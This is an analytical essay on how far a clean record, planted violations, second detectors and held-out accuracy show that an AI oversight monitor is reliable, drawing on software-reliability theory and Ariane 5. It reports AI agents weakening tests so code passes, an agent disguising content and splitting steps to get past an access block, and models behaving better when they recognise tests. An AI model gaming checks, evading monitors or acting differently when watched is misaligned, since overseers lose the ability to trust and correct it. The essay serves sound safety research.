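1. An agent commits a violation. If the agents behave well, or have only harmless tasks, the monitor has nothing to miss.
2. The monitor misses it. If the monitor catches the violation instead, the record is clean because the monitor works.
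3. Someone else notices that something is wrong. An agent might quietly weaken a test so that its code passes, and the code might then run for months without visible trouble.
4. That person recognises it as a violation. An engineer who finds files missing may blame a faulty script. NASA's managers saw damaged O-rings and came to describe the damage as allowable.
5. Somebody records it as a miss. A busy user may just undo the damage, or complain to a team that never checks whether the monitor flagged the session.

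Only a break at the second step is to the monitor's credit. Suppose agents commit 200 violations and the monitor misses half of them. People notice 2% of the missed ones, recognise half of what they notice and record half of what they recognise. The expected number of recorded misses is

200 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

and the chance of a completely clean record is about 61%. A perfect monitor would certainly have a clean record, so the likelihood ratio between a perfect monitor and one that misses half of everything is only about 1.6. If people noticed 40% of the missed violations instead, the bad monitor's chance of a clean record would drop to about 1 in 28,500. The monitor is equally bad in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how well people watch for its mistakes.

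Hahn and colleagues studied epistemic closure, which means how complete a source of information is. If a railway timetable doesn't list a stop at Hatfield, passengers can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. Their other example is a staff picnic whose organiser says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". That means little if nobody has replied yet, but a lot if everybody else has. In an experiment, 72 students rated the strength of such arguments for library catalogues, hospital notes, newspaper archives and timetables. Arguments that something was true because the source didn't contradict it averaged 3.36 out of 10 across the four sources, but 6.16 for the library catalogue. A developer's list of known misses could be as complete as a timetable if staff have to investigate and log every incident, or it could be more like the organiser's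 list of replies when few people have answered.

### Choosing the denominator

The hypothetical developer can cite either 10 million transcripts or forty known violations, but a miss rate is calculated only over violations. A transcript without a violation can only test whether the monitor raises a false alarm. If the 10 million transcripts contain 1,000 violations, a monitor that approves everything would be right 99.99% of the time.

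The developer can't use violations that only the monitor found to estimate how many it misses, because a violation that the monitor missed and nobody else found would not be recorded. For example, Anthropic says that its monitoring of internal use of Claude Opus 5 caught attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This figure is useful information about the model, but it excludes any attempts that the monitoring missed.

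The remaining forty cases are the only known ones in which a miss could have been noticed, since people found them without the monitor's help. The monitor caught all forty. Working out what miss rate that result supports takes a further calculation, which depends on whether the forty resemble the rest.

The violations that people report may well not be representative of all violations. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 violations are obvious, such as deleting a user's files, and 700 are subtle. The monitor catches every obvious one and a tenth of the subtle ones, so it misses 630, or 63% of the total. If users and engineers notice only obvious violations, the monitor will have caught every violation they report. Its record of forty out of forty will then stay perfect however long the developer waits.

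The bias can also go the other way. A user will notice a missing folder, while the transcript may show only a routine clean-up command that a monitor could easily miss. If most of the forty cases were like that, they would be harder than average for the monitor, and catching them all would be impressive. Somebody has to read the forty cases to find out which way the bias goes, but that is a fairly small job.

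### Planted violations and second detectors

A developer can test a monitor by planting violations. Staff write or generate transcripts in which an agent breaks the rules, mix them in with real ones and count how many of the planted transcripts the monitor flags. Because staff know how many they planted, they can count the misses without relying on anyone to notice or record them.

The result applies to real violations only if the planted ones are about as hard to catch. People can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of, and artificial transcripts may have oddities that give them away. Anthropic warned for this reason against treating its classifier's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks as the rate on real traffic. Pooling the results can also mislead. A monitor that catches all of 150 blatant planted violations and 25 of 50 subtle ones has caught 87.5% overall, but if real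 violations are mostly subtle, the relevant figure is closer to 50%.

Searching real transcripts by hand avoids the problem of artificial cases, but violations are rare. With 630 missed violations in 10 million transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 would contain less than one on average. Reviewers can find more by concentrating on riskier sessions, such as those in which an agent could change a live database, but the result then applies only to those sessions.

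Another method is to compare the monitor with a second detector, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the monitor finds A real violations, the second detector finds B, and C of them are the same, the estimated total is

total violations ≈ A × B / C

Suppose the monitor finds 300 violations and a team of reviewers finds 50, of which the monitor had flagged 30. The monitor's estimated catch rate is therefore 60%. If its 300 violations are 60% of the total, the total is about 500, and the monitor has missed about 200. The reviewers found 20 of those, leaving about 180 that nobody has found.

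The method assumes that the second detector is just as likely to find a violation that the monitor missed as one that it caught. If both are good at the obvious cases and bad at the subtle ones, their catches will overlap too much and the estimated catch rate will be too high. Two language models trained on similar text may well share blind spots, especially if they are versions of the same model. The developer's forty out of forty is an informal use of this method, with users and engineers as the second detector, and it gives an estimated catch rate of 100%. That estimate is reliable only if people are as likely to notice the violations the monitor misses as the ones it catches.

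### OpenAI's coding-agent monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of a real record of this kind (summarised in Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). It concerns a monitor for the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's models. It reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of the session's end and passes suspicious cases to people.

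Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found further incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

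The comparison with employee reports is the best evidence here about misses, because the monitor could have failed it. Tarre doesn't say how many reports there were, and catching four out of four would mean much less than catching four hundred out of four hundred. The further incidents also count in the monitor's favour, since they show that it can catch at least some things employees overlook. Staff's attempts to provoke bad behaviour work like planted violations, but calculating a catch rate from them would require knowing how many produced no alert.

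The absence of highest-severity alerts is evidence about the agents, but it is only as strong as the monitor's ability to detect scheming. Tarre describes an agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried to get round it by disguising suspicious content and splitting the work into steps that each looked harmless. The monitor caught this attempt, but a more skilful version would be harder to catch, and an attempt the monitor missed would produce no highest-severity alert.

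OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate on varied real traffic without more targeted tests. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects. The monitor also didn't cover a small share of traffic, less than 0.1%, mostly from unusual or local setups. With tens of millions of sessions, that could still mean thousands of unmonitored sessions, and they aren't a random sample.

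### Models that recognise a test

Developers also test agents by putting them in situations that might tempt them to misbehave. These tests are harder to interpret if the agent has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. If an agent behaves well because it recognises the test, there is no violation for the monitor to catch, so the monitor's record from that test will be clean whether or not the monitor works.

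Researchers usually measure whether a model can tell tests from ordinary use by showing it transcripts of both and asking which are which. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Needham and colleagues (2025) tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts, and the best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on newer material and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. The overall scores of the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts differ. Li and colleagues also note that models may recognize more when asked directly than they would notice unprompted, and that the method relies on honest answers.

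*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate things. The easiest to observe is a model's statement in its written reasoning that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* described such statements in 2025, and Li and colleagues report that they appeared in up to a third of one set of runs. Fortune (2025) reports that, later that year, Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception in tests were partly due to its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said that it was in a test.

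A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in the internal activity of all six openly available models they studied, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 has significant rates of awareness that it doesn't always put into words. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code slightly differently when being tested. The difference in behaviour remained when they suppressed every statement of awareness they could detect.

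The evidence on whether ordinary models act on their awareness of being tested is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but it cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

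Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something different at OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted it substantially in the other. A clean result would, if anything, have been harder for these models to get in a test than in real work. But a model with something to hide might behave quite differently, because it would have a reason to do better when it thought someone was checking.

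Suppose a test reveals 90% of the unsafe models that don't recognise it as a test, but an unsafe model recognises it 95% of the time and then behaves well. The test then reveals only 4.5% of unsafe models, so a clean result is almost as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. A clean result lowers a 20% chance that the model is unsafe to only about 19%, the same as with the very weak test in the earlier example. If an unsafe model recognised the test half the time, a clean result would lower the chance to about 12%.

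### Making tests informative again

These figures assume a single test. If a developer runs 100 different scenarios and the model recognises each with a probability of 95%, it will mistake about five for real use, and any of them might expose it. More convincing scenarios would raise that number. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Signs of test awareness inside Claude Opus 4.6 became less common or stayed level in all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

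Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested by using a pair of models, one that translates its internal activity into a written description and one that tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. In 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts showed this awareness, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. With a tool like this, a developer can give more weight to clean results from scenarios that the model seems to have believed were real. However, the descriptions often contain wrong details, and on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool detected less awareness than the model openly stated. They recommend using it to compare tests rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

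Knowing that a model is aware of being evaluated still doesn't show how much that awareness changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos 5.2 for this gap. Anthropic reported that awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, but did little to estimate whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Running an experiment like peralice's on many tasks would help to answer that.

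Records of real use avoid much of the problem, because most of the sessions are genuine. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison was possible only because OpenAI had such records, and the company has started to track the gap between tests and real work. But a person or a system first has to find the bad behaviour in those records. If the monitor whose reliability is in question does this, the comparison will also leave out any bad behaviour the monitor misses.

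## How much reliability a failure-free record supports

A monitor that misses one violation in fifty would still catch forty out of forty about 45% of the time. A record of forty catches and no misses therefore can't show that the monitor never misses, though it can make high miss rates implausible.

Suppose the monitor misses each violation with the same probability *p*, and one miss makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it catches *n* violations in a row is then

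(1 − p)^n

For forty violations this is 13% if *p* is 5%, and 1.5% if *p* is 10%. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. If U is that value,

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *n* is 40, U is 7.2%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about thirty trials the limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons at a time when some were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

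The developer's record is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. If its agents commit 1,000 violations next year, the monitor could miss about 70 of them. Counting all 10 million transcripts as trials would wrongly give a limit of 3 in 10 million.

The 95% means that a monitor with a miss rate above 7.2% would have had less than a 5% chance of this record, which is close to what Mayo means by severity. It doesn't by itself mean that the miss rate is 95% likely to be below 7.2%, since that would require a prior. A Bayesian who began by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now be 95% sure that it is below 7.0%, so here the two readings give nearly the same bound.

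The same formula shows how many clean trials a developer needs for a given claim.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The committee might require 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one planted violation in a hundred. To meet that standard, the developer would have to plant 299 violations and the monitor would have to catch them all. If the monitor missed one, the developer would need to plant 473 in total.

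Tests of AI models are often too small to reach the table's lower rows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to sets of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still give them at a rate of 0.57%. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand has a 73% chance of giving none on a widely used set of 313 prompts. Even the largest set the paper reviews, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out that rate.

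### What the limit takes for granted

The formula is valid only if the forty violations are a fair sample of all violations, which they may not be. One rough check is to sort the forty by kind and count the kinds that turned up only once. If there are eight, a standard estimate of the chance that the next violation will be of a new kind is 8/40, or 20%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits on this chance and tests them on samples from 4,961 recorded sessions in which the true answer is known. The check can't detect kinds of violation that people would never notice.

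The trials also have to be independent. If the forty violations came from eight sessions, with five near-identical violations in each, they count as something closer to eight trials, and the limit rises to 31%. Repeated attempts also matter. If the monitor misses 7% of violations and attempts are independent, an agent that tries ten times would get at least one violation past it about half the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies agents whose separate actions add up to a campaign, finds that a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk of the whole campaign only if one also has a model of the harm failures cause.

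A single figure for all violations can hide a weakness in the kind that matters most. If thirty of the forty were deleted files and ten were leaks of private data, the limit for leaks alone is 26%. It rises to 31% if the developer wants 95% confidence that the limits for both kinds hold at once. For software that reads financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise sets a separate maximum error rate for each check that the software must pass before it may work without a person.

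Somebody also has to recognise each miss correctly. If the staff who checked the forty cases counted a flag raised for an unrelated reason as a catch, the record hides a miss. The formula also doesn't account for a developer testing several monitors and then choosing to report the one with the best result. If a developer tests twenty monitors that each miss 7.2% of violations, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will catch forty out of forty.

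The software safety engineers Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor object to the whole approach in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). They point out that software doesn't wear out or fail by chance as hardware does, and that its probability of failure often changes from one run to the next. In one of their examples, a program with a counter that wraps round to zero after 65,535 could run 65,535 times without a fault and would be certain to fail on the next run. In another, a program that can't handle 29 February is started on 1 March 2016. It would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020.

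*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the usual reply, that "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure. A given input may always trigger the fault, but nobody knows when that input will arrive, so probability is still needed. This seems right for a monitor, which faces violations that its developer can't predict. The counter and the leap year are still useful warnings, because both sets of trials left out a condition that was bound to occur. A monitor that has only processed short transcripts could have the same problem when agents start working for days at a time.

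### Why testing runs out

A limit of 7% may sound fairly reassuring until one asks how long the clean record will last. Suppose again that every miss rate was equally likely at the start. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If *m* equals *n*, this is just over one half, however large *n* is. After forty clean violations, the chance of another forty is 51%, and the chance of another 400 is 9%.

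*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses the equivalent result for running time to show why testing can't establish very high reliability. It starts from a common requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). An observer with no other evidence would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of surviving another billion.

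They then asked whether better prior beliefs could make up for a shorter test. In their example, an observer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. With one prior that allows this conclusion, the observer already believes before any test that the chance is 46%. The test raises it only to 50%, so the observer has to justify nearly all the confidence in some other way.

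Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

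Fixing faults during testing brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as they found it. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

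Developers can't assume that combining several programs solves the problem, because the programs may fail on the same inputs. If two monitors each miss 1% of violations and their misses are independent, both will miss the same violation only once in 10,000 times. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 versions of a program written separately and running them on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, which is enough to make failures coincide even if the programmers never communicate. To check directly that two monitors together miss fewer than one violation in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 clean trials of the pair, as many as for a single monitor with the same target.

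Despite these results, testing can still support some useful claims about an oversight component. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of ordinary violations takes far less than a billion clean hours, and few monitors come close to the reliability that aircraft software needs. Anthropic's coding classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions in one set. Testing can't provide enough evidence when the developer wants to rely on a monitor to stop something so harmful that even one miss in 100,000 would be too many, such as an agent sabotaging the company's security. Showing that the miss rate is below that level would take about 300,000 clean trials, and the developer may never have seen a real case.

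### What Littlewood and Strigini said later

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message "still valid" after about twenty years. Requirements had become harder to demonstrate in that time. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had needed a probability of failure on demand no higher than 1 in 10 million, while the one proposed for a newer reactor design needed 1 in a billion.

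They also objected that many papers had wrongly cited them as saying that nobody could establish a probability of failure on demand lower than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had never set such a limit, and thought it would be absurd to apply the same one to every system. What a developer can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the developer can pay for. They were equally unhappy with people who used their argument to defend the existing rules for aircraft software on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate the required figure anyway.

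Cheaper computing lets developers simulate far more tests than they could in 1990, so the main doubt is less often about the number of trials and more often about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is right. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models on variations of school mathematics problems, with evaluations of a million trials. Where it found no failures, it reports an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate. A developer could test a monitor on a million planted violations in much the same way. However, a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, while a million artificial violations may all differ from real ones in the same respect.

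Littlewood and Strigini would put more emphasis on confidence in a claim, as distinct from the claim itself, if they were rewriting the paper. Careful design and review raise the probability that a program has no relevant faults, which the two call its probability of perfection. Such work doesn't show that the program fails once in 10,000 uses rather than once in 1,000.

### Evidence from before the record began

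A chance of perfection changes the arithmetic considerably, because a perfect component will never fail however long people use it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving *n* independent uses as

P(no failure in n uses) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)^n

where *c* is the probability that the software has no faults that matter, and *f* is its probability of failure per use if it does have them. The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays the same. If *c* is 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of lasting for any number of uses.

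The clean record is still needed for the other 10%, since faulty software might fail almost at once. To work out how much the record helps, a Bayesian needs a prior for *f*, and there is rarely a good basis for one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that experts tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Few people have that experience with the failure rates of critical software.

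Strigini and Povyakalo call it deceptively cautious to treat every value of *f* as equally likely. The assumption looks cautious because it means that faulty software fails half the time on average. But software that fails half the time would almost certainly fail within a few trials, so a short clean record rules out most of the bad possibilities. Confidence then rises quickly, even though no one had a reason to think that faulty software would be so easy to catch.

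### Assuming the worst

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "there is a 90% chance that this component is perfect", instead of choosing a full prior. The method then searches all the priors consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest reliability that any of them predicts after the observed record.

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that when the only stated belief is a chance of perfection, the worst prior puts the rest of the probability on a single value of *f*. That value is low enough that a component could easily have passed all the tests, but high enough that it could still fail quite soon. The clean record would already have ruled out a high value, and a tiny one would make the component nearly as good as a perfect one.

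Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, turn this into a simple upper limit on the expected probability of failure after *n* clean trials:

(1 − c) / (c × (n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))^n

Take a component with a 90% prior chance of perfection and 1,000 clean trials.

1. The worst value of *f* is about 1 in 1,001.
2. A component that bad would pass 1,000 trials about 37% of the time.
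3. Before the trials, the odds that the component was of this kind and not perfect were 1 to 9. The record multiplies them by 0.37, which gives about 0.041.
4. Multiplying 0.041 by 1/1,001 gives an expected failure probability of about 4 in 100,000.

Without any prior belief in perfection, and with every failure probability equally likely at the start, the same 1,000 trials would give an expected failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. The 90% belief in perfection makes the result about 25 times lower. With a prior chance of perfection of only 50%, the formula gives about 37 in 100,000.

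For most monitors, it is hard to see what would justify a 90% chance of perfection. Engineers justify such a figure by checking the design against explicit requirements. Rushby points out in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that systems built by machine learning have no such requirements or readable design, only training data. He suggests monitoring them with simpler programs that check written safety rules. A short program that blocks every command to delete a particular database might well be perfect at that job. A language model judging whether an agent went beyond what its user wanted will almost certainly make mistakes, and even the people who want to rely on it tend to admit this.

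A single recorded miss also rules out perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that this makes the argument fragile but see the fragility as an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers do take it out of service until they understand why. Developers don't usually do this after a monitor's first miss, which suggests they never thought the monitor was perfect.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

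Assessors can state beliefs about imperfect components too, but coarse beliefs may justify very little. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who gives only the probability that the failure rate is below a certain threshold. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a monitor misses fewer than one violation in 10,000, and the monitor then catches 9,999 and misses one. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts the 90% on a miss rate of exactly zero, which the one miss rules out, and the other 10% arbitrarily close to a miss rate of 100%. The assessor can therefore guarantee zero reliability, no matter how many violations the monitor has caught.

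A result of zero means that the assessor hasn't given evidence against the worst possibility, because the method can only be as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and the observations allow. Salako and Muhammad therefore call it "misguided" to object that this result is too conservative because the monitor has obviously been catching violations. An assessor who can also support a belief that the monitor is very reliable but not perfect will get a better result.

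They compare the two approaches on a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. If the prior makes every failure probability equally likely, the claim needs 4,602 demands without a failure. In one version of the worst-case calculation, the assessor keeps only three facts from that prior: how much probability it puts below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The same claim then needs 46,861 demands without a failure. The difference of about 42,000 demands comes from assuming the exact shape of the prior, which hardly anyone could defend in detail.

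Salako and Muhammad are right about what the assessor can guarantee, but a guarantee of zero is a poor guide to what to believe. Nobody who watched a monitor catch 9,999 of 10,000 violations would expect it to miss the next one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several limits.

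The problem is clearest in comparisons. Suppose a human reviewer has caught ten violations out of ten and the monitor forty out of forty. The upper limits on their miss rates are 26% and 7%, which makes the monitor look much safer only because it had more trials. A committee choosing between them needs a best estimate of each miss rate and its uncertainty. The worst case is more useful when the developer bears the burden of persuasion and claims its evidence is enough, because it shows how much of that claim rests on beliefs the developer hasn't supported.

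Developers don't have to show that a system will be reliable for its whole lifetime before they deploy it. Rushby and colleagues suggest that this is how new aircraft can enter service after fairly short flight tests. At first the evidence only has to support a few months of flying by a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong, those months become evidence for a longer period with more aircraft. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that, in the worst case, software that had a 50% prior chance of being perfect and has run for a year without failure has more than an 80% chance of another failure-free year at the same level of use. A developer could widen its agents' permissions in similar steps, provided that people would notice the monitor's misses at each stage and that conditions stayed much the same.

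### Ariane 5 and software that had worked before

Engineers often call a component "proven in use" when it has a long record in an earlier product. Some safety standards quantify this argument. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, that lists how many failure-free demands existing software needs for each level of integrity. At 95% confidence, the lowest level requires 300 and the highest 300,000, the numbers the rule of three gives for failure probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The software must also be the same version and face the same pattern of demands as before. Daniels and Tudor report pressure from industry to accept service history for software not developed to a safety standard.

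The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, shows that software that has worked well can fail when the demands on it change. About 37 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, the rocket lost its guidance information and soon veered off course and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

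One part of the software aligned the inertial reference system before launch. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped at the last moment. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed grew too large for the software to convert, and the computer shut down. The backup had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran identical software.

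The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this sort of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they thought these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true on Ariane 4, where the rocket's path kept the failed variable well below its limit. Successful Ariane 4 flights, however many, could not have revealed the fault, so they provided no evidence about whether it would occur on Ariane 5.

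The Board found that engineers could have exposed the failure on the ground by feeding the real unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 flight path. Nobody ran this test, partly because the project's partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight used other software in place of the unit. The Board thought there were sound technical reasons for this substitution, but saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated such critical equipment.

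The Board also criticised the view that software should be "considered correct until it is shown to be at fault". It favoured presuming that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can demonstrate that it is correct. The Board was discussing software whose failure would put the whole mission at risk, and the relative costs support its view there, since the missing test would have cost far less than the lost rocket. One accident can't show that this is the right rule for all software, and the Board wrote with hindsight.

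### When the model changes and the monitor stays

A developer faces a similar problem when it replaces the model behind its agents but keeps the same monitor. The monitor's record is based on violations by the old model. The new model may commit different kinds of violations or describe them differently in its transcripts, so the record may not carry over even though the monitor's code hasn't changed.

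Suppose the monitor catches every obvious violation and half of the subtle ones. If 2% of the old model's violations were subtle, the monitor missed 1% of them all and had a 67% chance of catching forty out of forty. If 40% of the new model's violations are subtle, the same monitor will miss 20%. (A monitor built by machine learning may also do worse on unfamiliar transcripts of any kind, which is a problem for held-out accuracy as well.)

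The old record may still be some evidence of reliability if there is reason to think the new violations are no harder to catch. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works out a conservative version of this argument for self-driving cars that move to a new setting. In its example, 9% of scenarios in the new setting are adverse, compared with 14% in the old one, which supports a belief that the new setting is probably no more dangerous. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the assessor's confidence in the car is 84% without earlier evidence, and about 90% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. Beyond that, more old evidence adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two settings are alike.

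Last year's test results may not hold for a new AI model. A more capable model could be better at hiding what it does, and its developer will probably give it harder tasks. A committee that normally presumes the old results still hold should therefore drop that presumption when the model changes. The burden of production then falls on the developer again. To meet the 1% standard for the new model, the developer would need about 299 violations typical of that model, and the monitor would have to catch all of them. Replaying the forty old violations would show only that the monitor can still catch those.

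## What held-out accuracy shows and does not show

If the monitor is a trained classifier, the developer can quote its held-out accuracy as well as its clean record. Suppose its builders held back 4,000 labelled transcripts, half of them violations, and the monitor missed 100 violations and raised 20 false alarms. It classified 3,880 transcripts correctly, so its held-out accuracy is 97%.

This figure estimates the chance that the monitor will judge one more transcript correctly, provided the transcript comes from the same source as the 4,000. Sampling error is only about half a percentage point either way, and 2,000 violations give a much better estimate of the miss rate (5%, give or take one point) than the forty in the monitor's record. The weakness is the condition that new transcripts come from the same source. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*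 (2026) describes this condition as an assumption that tomorrow's inputs will resemble the ones used to calibrate the classifier.

Inferring "safe to rely on" from "97% accurate" also requires that the labels are right, that later cases resemble the test cases, that all errors matter about equally, and that nothing is seeking out the inputs the monitor gets wrong. A critic should say which premise is in doubt, and the burden of production then falls on the developer, who built the test set.

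### Whether the labels are right

If labellers make random mistakes in 2% of the labels, even a perfect monitor will score only about 98%, so held-out accuracy slightly understates its performance. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can make the monitor look better than it is. Suppose the labellers often overlook agents that quietly weaken a test so that their code passes. A monitor trained on those labels learns to approve such transcripts, and each approval counts as correct because the same people labelled the held-out set. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar point about reward models. Developers train them on human approval and then use human approval to judge the results, so failures in training and evaluation are correlated.

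Labels from language models can cause the same problem. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, used here to estimate how far to trust its answers. On long answers, the probes looked substantially more robust to new data when a language model supplied both the training and test labels than when an automatic score called AlignScore did. The language model's labels may have been better, or the probes may have learned patterns specific to its labeling.

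Cleaning up the labels can also make a test easier. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used GPT-4o to label its test conversations and discarded the ambiguous ones. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but a deployed monitor has to judge the ambiguous cases too.

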